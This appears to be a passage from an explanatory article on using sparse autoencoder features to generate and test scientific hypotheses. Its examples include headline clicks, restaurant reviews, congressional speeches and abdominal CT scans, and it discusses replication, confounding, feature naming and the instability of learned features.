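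$$\left|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts matching the phrase that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also match the phrase. If both are 80%, and the feature and the phrase each occur in 5% of texts, the two differences can be up to 0.21 apart. For headlines, the researchers measured differences of only 0.09 to 0.26, so the guarantee is weak in practice. The main support for a hypothesis comes from the test on new texts.

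The researchers first tested the method on a problem whose answer they knew. They gave a Wikipedia article the outcome "yes" if it belonged to one of five common topics, so the correct result was those five topics. The method found two exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed roads in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast.

They then used three real datasets. The first came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The others were Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table counts those that significantly predicted the outcome on new texts, with all 20 in the same regression so that near-duplicates would not raise a method's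 count.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam (names the units of a network trained to predict the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic (groups similar texts and names the groups) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses directly) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the autoencoder, explaining 78% of the variation against 76%. But its best hypotheses, such as that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", more or less restate the rating. The autoencoder's hypotheses included food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which a restaurant owner could act on.

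The comparison was slightly uneven. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while the autoencoder method used the stronger GPT-4o. NLParam and HypoGeniC also learned from at most 20,000 texts because they are expensive to run, although 200,000 reviews were available. However, Movva and colleagues did allow these two methods to cost up to 50 times as much as their own. Current language models can read many more examples at once, so asking one directly might now work much better.

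The hypotheses also added to earlier research. Economists had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still helped predict the party when the regression included the phrases. The list had "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase but didn't show what Democrats said about them. The matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies. This concept is familiar, and only its link to the party is new. The effects can also be small. None of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines had an AUROC above 0.58 by itself.

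Others have since adapted the method. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to find verbal habits that distinguish AI-written text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applies it to economics experiments in which people answer in their own words. Carlson tests every feature before naming any, and limits the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries.

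### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders had gained a poor reputation because simpler methods had beaten them in large comparisons. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that those comparisons tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. They think other methods are better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, but sparse autoencoders are better for finding concepts the researcher could not have specified.

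Peng and colleagues cite two studies of how well autoencoders handle known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than ordinary probes on the original representation, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the autoencoder did. Prompting a model to mention a concept also worked better than strengthening the matching feature. Peng and colleagues attribute the poorer detection to the information an autoencoder loses when it rewrites a representation.

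For unknown concepts, they cite the hypotheses about headlines and speeches, and an Anthropic study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" could have shown the same thing, but nobody would have known to train one.

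The distinction between detection and discovery fits this evidence well, though there is less support for the claim that features are useful for discovery. That claim rests mainly on two studies, and Peng and Movva led one of them. A better argument for it is that mistakes do less harm in discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines that mention surprise is a bad detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis about surprise, which researchers then test without using the feature.

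Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. By this definition, surprise was an unknown concept for headlines. AlphaZero's concept vectors were meant to capture ideas that chess players did not yet have, which is a stronger sense of "unknown".

### From CT scans to later diagnoses

Medicine is a harder test, because a scan may contain signs that doctors have no word for. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports on them, and laboratory results such as blood tests. They looked for associations in 20,391 scans of 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital and set aside data from other patients for testing.

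A separate network turned each kind of data into a representation. The network for scans, Merlin, had learned from scans paired with reports and diagnosis codes, so people's descriptions had already shaped what it represents. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network's representations and obtained 4,285 features: 3,315 from reports, 343 from images and 627 from laboratory results.

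As outcomes, they chose 141 diagnoses that the representations predicted well. A patient counted as a case if the diagnosis first appeared in the records one to four years after the scan. For each feature-diagnosis pair, they fitted a regression to estimate the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis change when the feature's activity increases by one standard deviation.

That made 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 pairs. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 of them would look significant by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of pairs. They also kept only features that raised the odds. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which they then tested unchanged on new patients.

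| Test group | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic, in other states | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

The Mayo Clinic had too few laboratory results, so only associations with images and reports could be tested there. An association counted as replicated if it had the same direction as before and passed a much looser threshold than the original one. Even so, fewer than 2% would have passed if none were real, so most of the associations clearly hold beyond the patients in whom they were first found.

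However, the figure of 4,463 overstates the number of separate discoveries. Seven of the features concern low albumin (a blood protein) or anaemia, and each predicted between 39 and 71 diagnoses. Many of the diagnoses also overlap, such as different stages of kidney disease. The analysis treats repeated scans of the same patient as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

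Many of the associations are already well known in medicine. For example, a feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) found in the reports predicted liver cancer in all four groups, with odds ratios from 1.64 to 2.55. These results are a useful check, because if the method missed known associations, there would be little reason to trust its other findings.

Holland and colleagues also ran the search with recorded diagnoses, which are labels hospitals already have, in place of the features. The diagnoses gave 15,274 associations, more than three times as many as the features, but only 49.1% of those replicated at the same hospital and 63.9% at the community hospital. The features had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had chosen outcomes that the networks predicted well.

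### Adjusting for other illnesses

A feature can predict a disease without having any part in causing it. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, predicts liver cancer, but cirrhosis can lead to both. To look for such cases, Holland and colleagues used the model

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid T, W) = \theta\,T + r(W)$$

where $Y$ is the diagnosis, $T$ is the feature's activity, and $W$ contains possible confounders. These were age, sex, race, weight for height, smoking and alcohol use, plus up to ten other features that predicted the same diagnosis. The function $r$ can take almost any shape, and the researchers estimated it with boosted trees. They also used trees to predict $T$ from $W$, and based their estimate of $\theta$ on the part of the feature's activity that the confounders could not predict. The adjusted odds ratio is $e^\theta$.

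Of the 4,463 associations, 1,198 (26.8%) held in the original patients. The ascites feature kept one of its ten associations with liver diseases, and the cirrhosis feature kept six of nine. The features for low albumin lost nearly all of theirs, probably because many illnesses lower albumin.

Even the associations that remained after adjustment may have common causes that the adjustment missed. The researchers did not adjust for any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, to avoid adjusting for its duplicates or consequences. But the most important confounders are often closely correlated with the tested feature, so this rule can exclude them too. For example, an enlarged spleen still predicted liver cancer after the standard adjustment, which left out features for liver disease because their correlation with an enlarged spleen was 0.46. When the researchers added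 cirrhosis and related findings by hand, the association weakened. They acknowledge that the results depend on the cutoff.

Medical records also reflect what doctors suspect. Two laboratory features captured abnormal heart tracings, but a doctor may order a tracing because they already suspect a heart problem, and diagnose it only later. Some patients probably already had the disease when they were scanned. Everyone in the study had some reason to get an abdominal scan, so the same features might predict much less in the general population.

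Upworthy's random assignment removes part of this problem for headlines, because differences between readers can't explain why one headline won. It still doesn't show which property of the headline made it win, since a headline that mentions shock may also be shorter or vaguer than its rival. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this in the second step by selecting features that predict the outcome after accounting for other variables the researcher lists.

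### Comparison with published markers

To test whether the features added to what doctors already knew, Holland and colleagues had an AI agent search 342,647 medical papers on 21 of the diagnoses. From the papers they reconstructed 411 published markers, such as low albumin or a liver score that combines age with three blood measurements. They fitted one model with the published markers and another with those markers plus ten of their own features per diagnosis.

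| Diagnosis | AUROC, published markers | AUROC with ten features added |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 | 0.749 | 0.774 |
| A common form of heart failure | 0.824 | 0.854 |
| Sepsis | 0.673 | 0.706 |
| Dementia | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.840 | 0.842 |

The average gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it is absent for dementia and Alzheimer's. In a separate comparison of the ten best markers of each kind, 64.8% of the features' associations replicated in new patients, compared with 41.2% for published markers. The published markers may have been at a disadvantage, because they came from studies of other patients and the researchers had to approximate some of them.

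A feature can improve prediction without being a new idea. For heart failure, the added features included an enlarged spleen, low blood-cell counts, signs of blocked bile flow and a build-up of waste products in the blood, all of which doctors have long known. At most, their link to this kind of heart failure is new. Even that is uncertain, because the markers came from only 293 representative studies, and the search excluded papers with fewer than 50 citations unless they appeared in a leading journal.

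### Naming the features

Holland and colleagues named their features much as Movva and colleagues had. For each image feature, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read the radiologists' reports on 20 scans in which the feature was active and 20 in which it was not, then wrote a one-sentence description. The researchers tested the description by giving it to the model with 40 new reports in random order and asking it to pick out the 20 from scans in which the feature was active. They accepted the description if at least 75% of the answers were right. Random guessing would reach 75% only about once in a thousand tries, but an accepted description can still lead to wrong answers on up to ten of the 40 reports.

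Among features that predicted at least one diagnosis, 88.6% of report features passed, compared with only 52.5% of image features. The image features that didn't pass are the most interesting candidates for something new, since they predict disease and radiologists don't consistently write about them.

An unnamed feature may match something doctors already recognize. One such feature predicted sepsis and other infections. When radiologists looked at the scans in which it was most active, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Doctors already knew this sign, and earlier research had linked blocked bowels to infection, but the reports had not mentioned the sign reliably.

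Another feature, I87, was hard to explain. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. Holland and colleagues covered small blocks in each of 15 scans and measured how much the feature's activity fell. The activity depended mainly on the spleen, the liver, the upper bowel and nearby veins. The feature was often active in patients without a gallbladder, but this did not explain its predictions. The researchers suggest that Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that nobody had recognised.

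I87 is probably the study's best candidate for a new concept. But a feature that predicts nearly everything could also be a mixture of several known signs of poor health, and some of the other features did combine distinct findings. To settle the question, radiologists would have to find a visible pattern, describe it, and recognise it in new scans without the network's help.

Automatic naming makes it harder to discover properties that nobody has described. A language model produces the names using existing words and, in the CT study, what radiologists chose to write down. The tests favour names that a language model can apply. An undescribed property would tend to fail these tests, or receive the name of something familiar that often occurs with it.

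In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry, that researchers may find meaningful features only in subjects they already understand. They studied networks trained on microscope images of cells without text or labels. Some of the features they extracted corresponded to cell types or the effects of switching off particular genes, while others corresponded to light leaks and dead cells. This shows that a network doesn't need text to form recognisable features. However, the researchers used experts and existing labels to recognise them, so the worry remains for features that experts don't recognise and existing labels don't cover.

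### Different features from the same data

The list of features also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same data, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and called the pair shared if their directions were similar enough. For Pythia, a small language model, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3, 30% were shared.

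Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so any single autoencoder misses features that another would find. Autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features, which Movva and colleagues and Holland and colleagues both used, varied more than those trained with an L1 penalty.

The associations with disease held up in new patients, so this doesn't make them false, but it does mean that the 397 features are one possible list. A second autoencoder trained on the same scans might lack I87 and contain some other unexplained feature. Training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur would be a useful check and take little compute. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a representation in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of what the network uses.

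Newer evidence is more encouraging. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that representations do have a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger one, up to 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. If the theory is right, common features should be fairly stable. Rare ones should be much less stable, and a sign of disease that doctors have overlooked may well be rare.

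### Translating representations into text

Some newer tools translate a representation directly into words, without an intermediate list of features. The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, applies one linear map per layer to read out the concepts that a language model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out noisy data when building the map and filters spurious words from the results. The output is still limited to existing words, so a concept without a name could appear only as words for related concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, by breaking them into components, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. That work includes tools that turn internal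 activity into text, which Anthropic already uses for some of its model monitoring. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
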